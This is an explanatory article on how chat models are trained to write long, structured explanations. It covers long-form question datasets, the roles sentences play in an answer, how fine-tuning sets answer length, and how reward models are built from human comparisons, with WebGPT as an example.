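# How chat models learn to write long, structured explanations

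## What a long explanatory answer is and how chat models are trained

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to reply to a user's messages. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on chat models. When a user asks one of them why bread goes stale or how a vaccine works, the reply is normally several paragraphs long. It usually gives a brief answer and then explains the mechanism, often with an example and sometimes with a caveat.

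Before any training as an assistant, a language model only continues text, and it may well continue a question with another question. Training on the standard question-answering tasks of the 2010s did little to teach models to write long explanations, because most answers in those tasks were a word or a phrase. Developers get long, organised explanations by training a model on example answers and then on judgments about which of two answers is better.

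### Questions that call for an explanation

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, count "How is pure mathematics researched?" as a long-form question, but not "Who is the president of the USA?", which has an answer of two or three words that anyone can check against a list. They needed a strict boundary because they were sorting about 900,000 prompts from Reddit, Stack Exchange and a chatbot comparison site to build a dataset of 1.3 million human choices between two answers. Coherence and completeness were the best predictors of which answer people chose.

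Under their definition, a long-form question expresses one well-defined need for information that requires a detailed answer of several sentences explaining, reasoning or describing a process. Most such questions ask why or how. The answer has to rest on facts or argument, which rules out requests for personal advice, opinions and recommendations. The definition also excludes sets of loosely related questions and any request that could be met with a single fact, a yes or no, a calculation, code or a poem.

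Length alone could not define a long-form question, since the same question can have correct answers of very different lengths. Grammar is a poor guide too. Jahan and colleagues count "Is it true that chameleons change color primarily to blend in with their surroundings?" as long-form, although it is phrased as a yes-or-no question, because a bare "no" would leave out the biology that the asker presumably wants. People can disagree about such judgments. When five students applied an early version of the definition to 100 questions, their agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With the revised definition and a harder set of questions, it was 0.55.

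The first large collection of long-form questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations that a small child could follow. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) gathered 272,000 of the forum's questions in *ELI5*. They kept a question only if readers had scored both it and at least one of its answers two or higher, and used the highest-scoring answer as the reference. These answers average 130.6 words, or between six and seven sentences. Answers average 3.2 words in SQuAD, a widely used reading-comprehension dataset, and 2.0 in TriviaQA.

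The gap comes from how researchers built the older datasets. A SQuAD answer is a string of words that the system can copy from a passage, which is easy to score but leaves little room for explanation. "Why" is the question word in 44.8% of ELI5 questions, compared with 1.4% in SQuAD and 0.2% in TriviaQA.

Reddit answers vary in quality, but Fan and colleagues read 500 of them and judged that 94.5% fully addressed the question. One that failed told someone who asked about flying a spaceship through Jupiter to read a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. The researchers also chose test questions whose wording didn't closely match any training question, although paraphrases got through.

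One question in the collection asks how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. The 327-word Reddit answer first corrects the question, explaining that jellyfish have no brain but do have a rough nervous system and innate behaviours. It then digresses slightly into their short lives and watery bodies. Fan and colleagues gave the same question to several models, along with passages from relevant web pages. One model could only copy sentences from those pages, and its answer began by dismissing "these hypotheses" without having introduced any. A language model trained on the questions, passages and answers produced a contradiction, "They can not move. They move.", followed by a long comparison of nerves with muscles. The best system was trained on several related tasks at once. Its answer stayed on the subject but was repetitive, describing the nervous system as consisting of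 "neurons, neurons, nerves, etc."

Fan and colleagues checked a sample of that system's answers against the web passages and found that 84% were relevant but only 19% were fully accurate. Raters preferred the human answer to the system's in about 86% of comparisons. These results are out of date, and any current chat model explains the jellyfish fluently. But the researchers used a software setting to force the models that composed their own text to write between 200 and 500 words, so we can't tell from the length of those answers whether the models had learned how much explanation a question needs.

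### What the sentences of an answer do

The muddle about nerves and muscles is long but unstructured. In a structured answer, different sentences have different roles. Xu, Li and Choi (2022), in *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, identified six such roles and had linguistics students assign one to each of 3,916 sentences written by people.

Some of the sentences came from ELI5 answers. Others came from WebGPT, an OpenAI project in which trained annotators searched the web and wrote answers from the pages they found. The rest came from Natural Questions, which pairs Google search queries with existing Wikipedia paragraphs. The table shows the share of sentences in each role.

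| Role | What the sentence does | ELI5 | WebGPT | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | States the main content of the answer, and could often stand alone | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Answer | Explains or elaborates on the summary | 30% | 28% | 21% |
| Example | Gives a real or hypothetical case | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| Auxiliary information | Adds background or related facts that the question did not ask for | 18% | 26% | 39% |
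| Organisation | Tells the reader how the answer will proceed | 1% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Miscellaneous | Names a source, limits the scope, points elsewhere or expresses a feeling | 10% | 0% | 0.1% |

A six-sentence Reddit answer on the benefits of marriage in the United States shows most of the roles at work. In paraphrase, with the label that the annotators settled on:

1. Your spouse becomes your legal next of kin and can make medical decisions for you or inherit your property. (Summary)
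2. If you are unmarried, those decisions fall to your parents. (Answer)
3. This is why marriage equality mattered. (Auxiliary information)
4. Suppose someone dies suddenly after 15 years with a partner: the partner had better hope that the in-laws approve. (Example)
5. If they do not, and there is no will, they could take the house and the money. (Example)
6. There are probably other benefits, but this is a big one. (Answer)

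The answer would still be complete without the third sentence, which is roughly how Xu and colleagues distinguish auxiliary information from the answer itself. The annotators did not find the distinction easy. One of them labelled the second sentence auxiliary because the rights of parents go beyond what the question asked, and annotators also disagreed on the labels for the last three sentences. Across the whole set, agreement was 0.44 on a scale like the one above, and annotators most often confused the answer with the summary or with auxiliary information. People disagree about how much of the surrounding material a question calls for, and anyone who wants to score explanations will face the same disagreement.

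Sentences outside the summary and answer roles make up 42% of the ELI5 answers, 37% of the WebGPT answers and about 44% of the Wikipedia paragraphs. Xu and colleagues describe this as around half. Much of a long answer therefore serves to make the rest easier to follow or to put it in context. The mix of roles depends on who wrote the text and why. The Wikipedia paragraphs contain the most auxiliary information because their editors had not seen the Google query, while Reddit users chat, cite personal sources such as the man who installed their heat pump, and complain about other replies. Organisational sentences ("There are a few reasons...") are rare in all three sources, although headings and signposts are now common in chat models' replies.

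The order of the roles varies much less than their proportions. In all three sets the summary and any organisational sentence tend to come early, explanation and examples fill the middle, and auxiliary information becomes more common towards the end. Current models appear to follow a fixed order more rigidly than people do, at least in opinion essays, a related genre. In the essays that *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares, models move from a supporting paragraph straight to a proposal in 29.4% of cases on *New York Times* topics, and human writers in 12.3%.

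None of the six roles depends on whether a sentence is true, so an answer can have a summary at the top and examples in the middle and still be nonsense. Xu and colleagues also had their annotators label answers written by a 2021 model, without instructing them to judge whether the content was correct. The model's answer to the question of whether animals know that they are going to die was a story about a dog that shared a room with a vacuum cleaner, ran around the house and died of exhaustion. The annotators labelled most of the story's sentences as examples, which was correct by the definition.

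### From predicting text to answering questions

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how training turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training has several stages, which all operate on the same small units of text.

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. The network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. One token marks the end of the answer, and the software stops when it picks that token.

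The length of an answer therefore depends on the probability of stopping at each step, not on a single decision. If that probability were a constant 1%, answers would average 100 tokens, and if it were 0.5%, they would average 200. In practice, it is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and rises where an answer might reasonably finish. Developers typically enforce a minimum length, like the one Fan and colleagues imposed, by blocking the end-of-answer token until the text is long enough.

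Developers start by training a base model. They run a network over an enormous quantity of web pages, books and code, repeatedly adjusting it to give more probability to the token that came next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. The resulting model contains a great deal of information about subjects such as jellyfish, but this training doesn't teach it to treat a question as a request. The RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and goes on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, which would be the right continuation on a page of quiz questions.

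Supervised fine-tuning teaches a base model to respond to a user's question with an answer. Developers collect demonstrations, each a question with an example answer, and insert special tokens that mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. They then continue the same next-token training on this material, but count only the answer's tokens towards the loss, so the model practises replying rather than asking. These tokens include the one that marks the end of the answer, so each demonstration also teaches the model where to stop. In an exercise that accompanies the RLHF Book, a small base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred updates it gives concise answers and ends them.

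A demonstration shows one acceptable answer, but not whether another answer would be better, slightly worse or much worse. Developers therefore also collect comparisons, in which a model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the one they prefer. Picking an answer is also far quicker than writing one, particularly when the question calls for several good paragraphs on a technical subject.

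People cannot read every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. This reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. The usual training method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

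Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices people actually made. Since the formula uses only the gap, a score of 5 is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same question. The formula also doesn't include people's reasons for their choices, so if the preferred answers were more accurate and also had tidier headings, the reward model may learn to score accuracy, headings or some blend of the two.

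Reinforcement learning uses the reward model to train a model called the policy, which usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the tokens of that answer more probable if the score was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. Supervised fine-tuning corrects the model one token at a time against text someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning has no target text and scores the finished answer. The score can therefore reflect properties of the whole answer, such as whether the summary comes first, whether the example fits the claim, and how long the answer is.

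This arrangement has an obvious weakness. The reward model has seen comparisons between ordinary answers, and its scores are a fair guide only for text that resembles them. A policy that searches freely for high scores may find strange text that the reward model happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Write p for the probability that the policy gives to an answer and q for the probability that the starting model would have given it. The policy then trains to raise

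score − β × log(p / q)

where β is a number that the developers choose. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a particular answer, that answer loses about 3β from its score. Averaged over the policy's answers, the penalty is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A large β keeps the policy close to the demonstrations it learned from. A small one lets it move further towards whatever the reward model prefers, good or bad.

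Developers now repeat and interleave these stages. For mathematics and programming, they often replace the reward model with an automatic check of whether the final result is correct. No such check exists for an explanation of how a jellyfish functions without a brain, so the score has to come from people's comparisons or from a model used in their place.

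## Why some training examples teach short answers and others long ones

A model's usual answer length comes largely from its demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning, before developers train any reward model.

### How a model learns when to stop

Take a question x and an example answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, where the last token, y_T, marks the end of the answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to lower

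loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)]

The final term falls when the model gives more probability to stopping at that point. At every earlier point, a high probability of stopping leaves less for the token that actually follows, so the loss rises. An answer of 300 tokens, counting the end marker, therefore trains the model to continue at 299 points and to stop at one.

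Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a model can stop only at the end of a sentence. Suppose also that whenever training answers reach the end of a sentence, a share s of them stop there. If the model stops with probability p, its average loss on that choice is

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

Training pushes the model to stop after each sentence as often as its examples do, because that is where the loss is lowest. If 90% of the training answers that reach a given sentence end there, the model learns to continue with probability 0.1. To reach a sixth sentence it must continue five times in a row, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If only 20% end there, the probability is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The average answer has 1.1 sentences in the first case and five in the second.

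In a real model, the probability of stopping also depends on the question, so the same model can learn to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter and a "why" question with four paragraphs. But it needs examples of both, because a model fine-tuned only on letters, labels and names has to extrapolate to explanations from answers that nearly always end within a few words.

The way developers average the loss also matters. If they average within each answer and then across answers, each token in a 1,000-token answer gets a hundredth of the weight of a token in a 10-token answer. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that this made their models worse at long outputs, so they gave every token equal weight.

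### Labels, option letters and names

In 2021 and 2022, researchers built large collections of instructions by rewriting existing datasets. Wei, Bosma and colleagues built one of these, FLAN, by taking 62 public datasets and writing ten templates for each (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, 2021). A template turns an entry into a request such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" For classification tasks, the researchers also listed the permitted answers in the prompt. They limited training answers to 256 tokens.

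As intended, a model trained on FLAN could handle types of task that it had not seen in fine-tuning, and it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in the prompt. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to 1,616 tasks and gave each a written definition, 57 words long on average.

In two instruction-tuning collections, Natural Instructions and an expanded version of FLAN, the instructions are often much longer than the answers. Many answers in Natural Instructions are "Yes", "No" or "positive", an option letter, or a short name taken from a passage. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) ranked the examples in both collections by the length of the answer relative to the prompt and divided them into three groups with equal numbers of tokens. In the lower two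 groups, the median answer was one token long in Natural Instructions and three in FLAN. Even in the top group, the median was only 9 tokens in Natural Instructions and 24.5 in FLAN.

Examples about the same subject can have short or long answers, depending on the task. One FLAN example asks for a positive Yelp review, and its answer is a full review. Another from the same source dataset supplies a long review and asks for its sentiment, and its answer is "positive". Only the first example gives the model any practice at writing.

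Conversational datasets have far longer answers. According to *How Far Can Camels Go* (2023), the average answer in Open Assistant, which volunteers and other contributors wrote from scratch, is about seven times as long as in the expanded FLAN. In ShareGPT, a collection of users' exchanges with chatbots, it is about eleven times as long.

### InstructGPT against FLAN and T0

OpenAI compared the two kinds of data while developing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, a similar collection. Contractors then compared the models' responses to prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted. They preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's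 79% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues described two differences between public datasets and their customers' prompts. Researchers design public datasets around tasks that a program can score automatically, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The team also thought that public datasets lacked the variety of real requests. Neither difference is about length, but tasks that are easy to score tend to have short answers.

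InstructGPT had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so its advantage did not come from its demonstrations alone. A fairer test of the demonstrations uses OpenAI's intermediate model, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. The FLAN model beat it in about 30% of comparisons and the T0 model in about 27%. Training on thousands of demonstrations of the tasks that customers wanted therefore worked better than training on a million examples of other tasks. However, the test favoured OpenAI's models, because many of its prompts came from people who were already using an earlier InstructGPT.

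The ranking reversed on different tasks. Wang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on Natural Instructions and tested it on 119 English tasks held out from training. It beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. When the reference is a single word, a correct answer in a full sentence gets a low score. Each model did better on the kind of request it was trained to handle.

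### Where long demonstrations come from

Developers can take long answers from internet forums, pay people to write them, or generate them with a stronger model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) relied mainly on forums. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 demonstrations: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction, 50 from Natural Instructions, and 200 they wrote themselves.

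Forum answers are free and often expert, but the people who wrote them were not writing as an assistant would. Zhou and colleagues took only top-ranked Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least ten. They discarded any that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers with phrases like "as mentioned". They selected Reddit examples by hand because the most popular replies there are often jokes. The remaining Stack Exchange answers averaged about 525 tokens, and the wikiHow articles averaged 1,811.

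Zhou and colleagues tested these choices on a smaller model with sets of 2,000 examples. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. The filtered answers also produced a better model than the wikiHow articles, although the articles are much longer. They attribute this to variety, because every wikiHow prompt asks how to do something, whereas Stack Exchange users ask all kinds of questions. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the model.

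GPT-3.5 assigned these grades under instructions that reserved the top mark for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so the grades measure layout as well as helpfulness. Layout probably does not explain why wikiHow did worse, since its articles are full of numbered parts and bullet points.

Hired writers give developers more control, as they did for WebGPT. OpenAI screened about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, gave them detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors wrote answers to real customers' prompts and had to work out what each customer wanted. But Zhou and colleagues found it laborious to write even 200 answers themselves, partly because they tried to keep a uniform tone and usually acknowledged the question before answering it.

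A stronger model can produce thousands of training answers cheaply. Researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate the 52,000 demonstrations in Alpaca, a widely used early set. Answers made this way carry over the stronger model's mistakes and habits, including how long its answers usually are. Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of the same base model on Alpaca and another on 1,000 examples of their own, and people tended to prefer the copy trained on the 1,000 examples.

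### Choosing examples by length

The Alpaca set has many short answers and some longer ones. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open base model from Meta, on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred this model to one trained on LIMA's hand-picked examples in 46.3% of comparisons and preferred the LIMA model in 28.3%, and the rest were ties.

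Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so Zhao and colleagues ran several checks. People who were asked to ignore length preferred the model trained on long examples to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. The researchers also blocked the end-of-answer token in the competing models until they had written 150 tokens, which made their answers about as long as the new model's. Both GPT-4 and a second judge still preferred the model trained on long examples. Making a model write more does not give it the material or structure it would have learned from long examples.

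Factors other than length also mattered. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite the same 1,000 answers, improving their structure and level of detail. Training on the rewritten set made the model's answers slightly shorter but raised its win rate against the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo from 3.16% to 6%. The benefit of choosing long examples also varied. A larger version of Llama 2 scored 5.32 out of 10 on a standard test when trained on the 1,000 longest examples, slightly below the 5.40 it scored when trained on the complete set.

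Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also trained models on the shortest answers from Alpaca and two other datasets, then compared them with models trained on the complete datasets. The score is wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, plus 1, so a model that wins as often as it loses scores 1 and a model that always loses scores 0. The models trained on the shortest answers scored 0.15, 0.19 and 0.21. A model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers scored 1.45.

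Shen also tested the Alpaca models on ELI5 questions. The model trained on the longest answers scored 19.1 on METEOR, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference answer, compared with 14.7 for the model trained on the full set and 11.5 for the base model. This is the most direct evidence on explanations, but it is weak because METEOR scores depend heavily on how many of the reference's words an answer includes, and a longer answer has more chances to include them.

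Selecting training examples by length causes two problems. Long answers usually come from different tasks than short ones. In the longest Alpaca examples, the verbs "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" account for 70% of the instructions, so a model trained on them is trained in composition, while one trained on the shortest examples is trained in naming and classifying. A thousand long answers also contain far more text than a thousand short ones, so the model trained on the long answers gets more training.

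Necula and colleagues dealt with the second problem by fixing the number of tokens rather than the number of examples. They scored every example in FLAN and Natural Instructions on four properties:

- its total length
- its response ratio, which is the number of tokens in the answer divided by the number in the prompt
- how similar the prompt and answer are in meaning, according to a small language model
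- how rare the words in the answer are

For each property, they sorted the examples, split them into three groups with about the same number of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. With two base models and two datasets, this took 48 training runs.

Response ratio was the most robust predictor of how useful the examples were. In every combination of model and dataset, training on the group with the highest ratios gave the lowest perplexity on held-out examples, meaning that the model predicted their answers best. Similarity in meaning between prompt and answer seemed to predict usefulness nearly as well on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the group with middling similarity did best. The researchers attributed this to response ratio, because about half of FLAN's high-ratio examples were in that middle group. When they removed those examples, the group lost its advantage.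 Removing the examples with the most similar prompts and answers hardly affected the results for response ratio.

An example can have a high response ratio without a very long answer. In FLAN, 85.5% of the examples with the highest ratios were in the group with the shortest total length. They typically pair a brief request with an answer of about a sentence, while the low-ratio examples pair a long passage with an answer of a word or two. The advantage of high-ratio examples may arise mostly because a model learns mainly from predicting the answer, not the prompt. In FLAN's high-ratio group, the answer makes up about a third of a typical example's tokens, compared with less than 3% in the other groups.

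The experiment has several limits. Necula and colleagues ran each configuration with a single random seed, used a 10% sample of the training data, and studied only the early part of fine-tuning. A language model also graded the answers from 1 to 10. The high-ratio models scored near the top, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

The main result therefore rests on perplexity, which can be a poor guide to the quality of an answer. When Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse as the model's own answers got better, and they chose the final version by hand. The held-out answers in the 2026 study are also mostly short, so a model could predict them well without explaining things well.

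### Teaching a model to write thousands of words

If a model learns when to stop from its demonstrations, the longest demonstrations should limit how much it can write. In 2024, Bai and colleagues found that none of eight leading models would write much more than 2,000 words, even when asked for a 10,000-word article on the history of the Roman Empire. To test whether demonstration length could explain this, they took 180,000 demonstrations from the training data of GLM-4-9B's chat version, removed every answer above a certain length, trained the base model on the rest, and asked it for articles of up to 4,000 words.

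| Longest answer allowed in training | Share of demonstrations kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two training sets differ by only about 2% of the demonstrations, yet the longest output doubled. The base model had read much longer documents in pretraining, but it lacked examples of an assistant writing responses that long.

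Asking an existing model for more demonstrations would not have raised the limit, because its answers would also have stopped at around 2,000 words. Bai and colleagues therefore broke each task into parts. They first had GPT-4o write a plan giving each paragraph's main point and its length, between 200 and 1,000 words. They then asked it to write one paragraph at a time, each time giving it the original request, the plan and everything it had written so far. The combined paragraphs came to as many as 20,000 words.

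When GPT-4o wrote all the paragraphs independently, coherence fell by about 6%. Writing them in sequence worked better, although the text sometimes repeated earlier points or included too many summaries.

Bai and colleagues used this method to answer 6,000 requests, mostly at lengths between 2,000 and 10,000 words, and added the results to the original demonstrations. Models trained on the combined set could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words in a single response. Their answers to requests for short texts did not become longer.

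Other long texts did not work as well. Bai and colleagues selected 6,000 long documents from pretraining data and had a model invent a request that each might answer. Training a model on these pairs did not help it meet length requirements, and it lowered the quality of its writing. They suspect that the documents were too messy and the invented requests too unlike those of real users.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, found that about 71% of the requests in the 6,000 examples did not specify a length, and that in some others the answer was far from the requested length. One user asked for a 50,000-word story about vampires and werewolves, but the answer was about 16,000 words long. Chen and colleagues kept only the 666 examples whose answers were close to the requested length.

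The test of the smaller set used Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open chat model that scored 49 out of 100 for keeping to a requested length. Training on all 6,000 examples, mixed with an equal number of general demonstrations, raised the length score to 53 but lowered writing quality from 86 to 80. Training on the 666 examples, mixed with about 13,000 general demonstrations, raised the length score to 76 and lowered quality to 83. The two mixtures differ in more than the filtering, but the gap suggests that a model benefits from examples whose length matches the request, not just from long examples.

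That is a problem for ordinary explanations, because someone who asks why bread goes stale does not give a word count. These experiments show that demonstrations limit how much a model can write, but they provide less evidence about what determines whether it writes three paragraphs or ten when the question doesn't specify a length.

### Whether fine-tuning teaches only form

A small set of demonstrations can greatly change how a model answers. To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with users. On this view, the base model already has what it needs to explain how a jellyfish functions, and the demonstrations teach it what form the explanation should take.

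The main evidence in "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" is the paper's own model, which was fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations. When people compared its answers with those of GPT-4 in April 2023, they judged them as good or better in 43% of cases, and in 65% of cases when the comparison was with an earlier OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The demonstrations contain about 750,000 tokens, roughly as much text as five or six novels. That is far too little to cover all the subjects the model could discuss, so most of what it knew must have come from pretraining.

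Very few examples were needed to change the form of the model's answers. An early version of Zhou and colleagues' model struggled when a request specified the parts of an answer. They added six demonstrations with such requirements, including a product page with set headings. The model could then write a marketing plan with the five sections a user had asked for, although none of the demonstrations was a marketing plan. Adding 30 conversations also raised the share of excellent replies in extended chats from 45% to 76%.

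Fine-tuning can also improve scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the base model averaged 53.1% on a group of these tests, compared with 55.9% for the version trained on LIMA's examples and 56.4% for the version trained on the rewritten Alpaca answers. Because all three models started with the same knowledge, Zhao and colleagues think fine-tuning made the models better at following the steps of a task. This fits the hypothesis only if "form" includes much more than tone and layout. *What makes Reasoning Models Different* (2025) also argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier studies suggested.

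Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis token by token in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They had a fine-tuned model write an answer, then gave the base model the same text up to each point and checked how highly it ranked the fine-tuned model's next token. If the base model ranked that token first, fine-tuning had not changed the choice of token at that point.

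The results depended on the fine-tuning method. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small number of added parameters. With LoRA, most of the differences from the base model came in the first 5% of each sentence, often in words such as "However" and "typically". The rest of the sentence was usually what the base model would have written. Increasing the training data from 1,000 examples to 326,000 barely affected the quality of the answers. These results fit the hypothesis well.

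Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, changed the models much more. It altered whole sentences, including their factual content, often for the worse. When Ghosh and colleagues asked a fully fine-tuned model what causes the northern lights, it described places to see them, which it had picked up from a training example. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases from such models and traced 87% of them to training examples about similar concepts, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from models trained with LoRA. So fine-tuning can teach content as well as form, but in these experiments the models often used that content in answers where it didn't belong.

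Long demonstrations risk teaching a model to invent facts. The LIMA examples include detailed answers by people who knew their subjects well, and a smaller model may not have learned the same facts in pretraining. Fine-tuning still trains it to produce those details. Ghosh and colleagues found that a Llama-2-7B model fully fine-tuned on these examples often began an answer correctly, then made up facts to continue when its knowledge ran out.

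To test whether long training examples were causing the model to make false statements, researchers had GPT-4 remove inessential details from the LIMA answers, then trained the model again on the shortened versions. The retrained model made fewer false statements, and GPT-4 rated its answers as more factual and helpful but less thorough. When the model knew the subject, training on the original long examples could produce a better explanation.

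Another comparison suggests that adding specialist facts in fine-tuning may not help. On medical questions, a model fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples did worse than one trained with LoRA on 1,000 general examples. The two models differed in training method as well as data, so the medical facts may not have caused the difference. Ghosh and colleagues also didn't separate the training facts that the base model already knew from those it didn't. Their results are therefore indirect evidence that training on unfamiliar facts increases false statements, although such an effect would explain the answers that start well and end with made-up claims.

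## Training a reward model on human comparisons of answers

The loss in supervised fine-tuning measures how well a model predicts a demonstrator's words, not how good its answer is. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't separate serious errors from trivial ones. If a demonstration says that jellyfish "have no brain", a model that gives "no" a probability of 10% gets the same penalty as it would for giving 10% to "also" elsewhere in the demonstration because it expected "too".

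Imitation also teaches a model to reproduce the full range of its demonstrations, including the poor ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a perfect imitator would repeat half the time. During training, the model always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes.

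A comparison addresses these problems more directly. Both answers usually come from the model itself, so the rater is choosing between things the model already tends to write. As Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the RLHF textbook, the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, and a model can learn from a pair even when both answers are wrong.

Stiennon and colleagues used human comparisons to train models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, about a third of the gap between the two methods came from the comparison-trained model's longer summaries. The researchers had no equally expensive set of new demonstrations to test against, so we can't tell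 from the experiment whether raters' time is better spent comparing summaries or writing them.

### From choices to scores

The formula that reward models use to turn two scores into a probability comes from a statistical model of paired contests, the Bradley–Terry model. Give each answer a positive strength, and let its chance of winning be its share of the combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

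If we write each strength as e^r, where r is the answer's score, then dividing the top and bottom by e^(score of A) gives the formula introduced earlier, 1 / (1 + e^−(difference in scores)). This is the logistic function, written σ(difference). Each one-point increase in the difference multiplies the odds in A's favor by e, or about 2.72.

The reward model's loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the choice the rater made:

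loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

| Lead of the preferred answer | Probability given to the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Each update pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. That probability is 0.88 in the top row and 0.12 in the bottom row, so the model learns most from comparisons it gets badly wrong.

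Raters often disagree, and how they split determines the score gap that minimizes the loss. If 73% prefer A and 27% prefer B, the average loss is lowest when A's score is higher than B's by log(0.73 / 0.27), which is about 1. The gap therefore reflects how reliably people choose one answer, not how much better it is. A small improvement that everyone notices can raise an answer's score a lot, while a serious factual error that few raters catch may barely lower it.

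The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, A must beat C 88% of the time. But a rater might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its example, and no set of scores can represent that cycle.

To build a reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. Only the differences between scores matter, so developers can choose the zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries had an average score of zero.

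### WebGPT

In OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues applied this method to explanations. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model issued commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. After browsing, it wrote an answer from the question and the quoted passages, which appeared with the answer as references.

The researchers collected about 6,200 demonstrations of people doing the same task and about 21,500 comparisons between two of the models' answers. ELI5 supplied the questions for 92% of the demonstrations and 98% of the comparisons. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so choosing between answers was not much quicker than writing one. Raters had a lot to check. They judged how trustworthy each reference was, marked how well it supported each claim, and did the same for the other answer before giving an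 overall verdict. The instructions asked them to weigh these points, roughly in this order:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it adds other helpful information
4. whether it is coherent and cites its references correctly
5. how much irrelevant information it contains

The references made fact-checking manageable. Checking a claim without them could require expert knowledge and a long search, and two raters might still disagree. Nakano and colleagues instead asked raters whether a reliable reference supported the claim or whether it was common knowledge.

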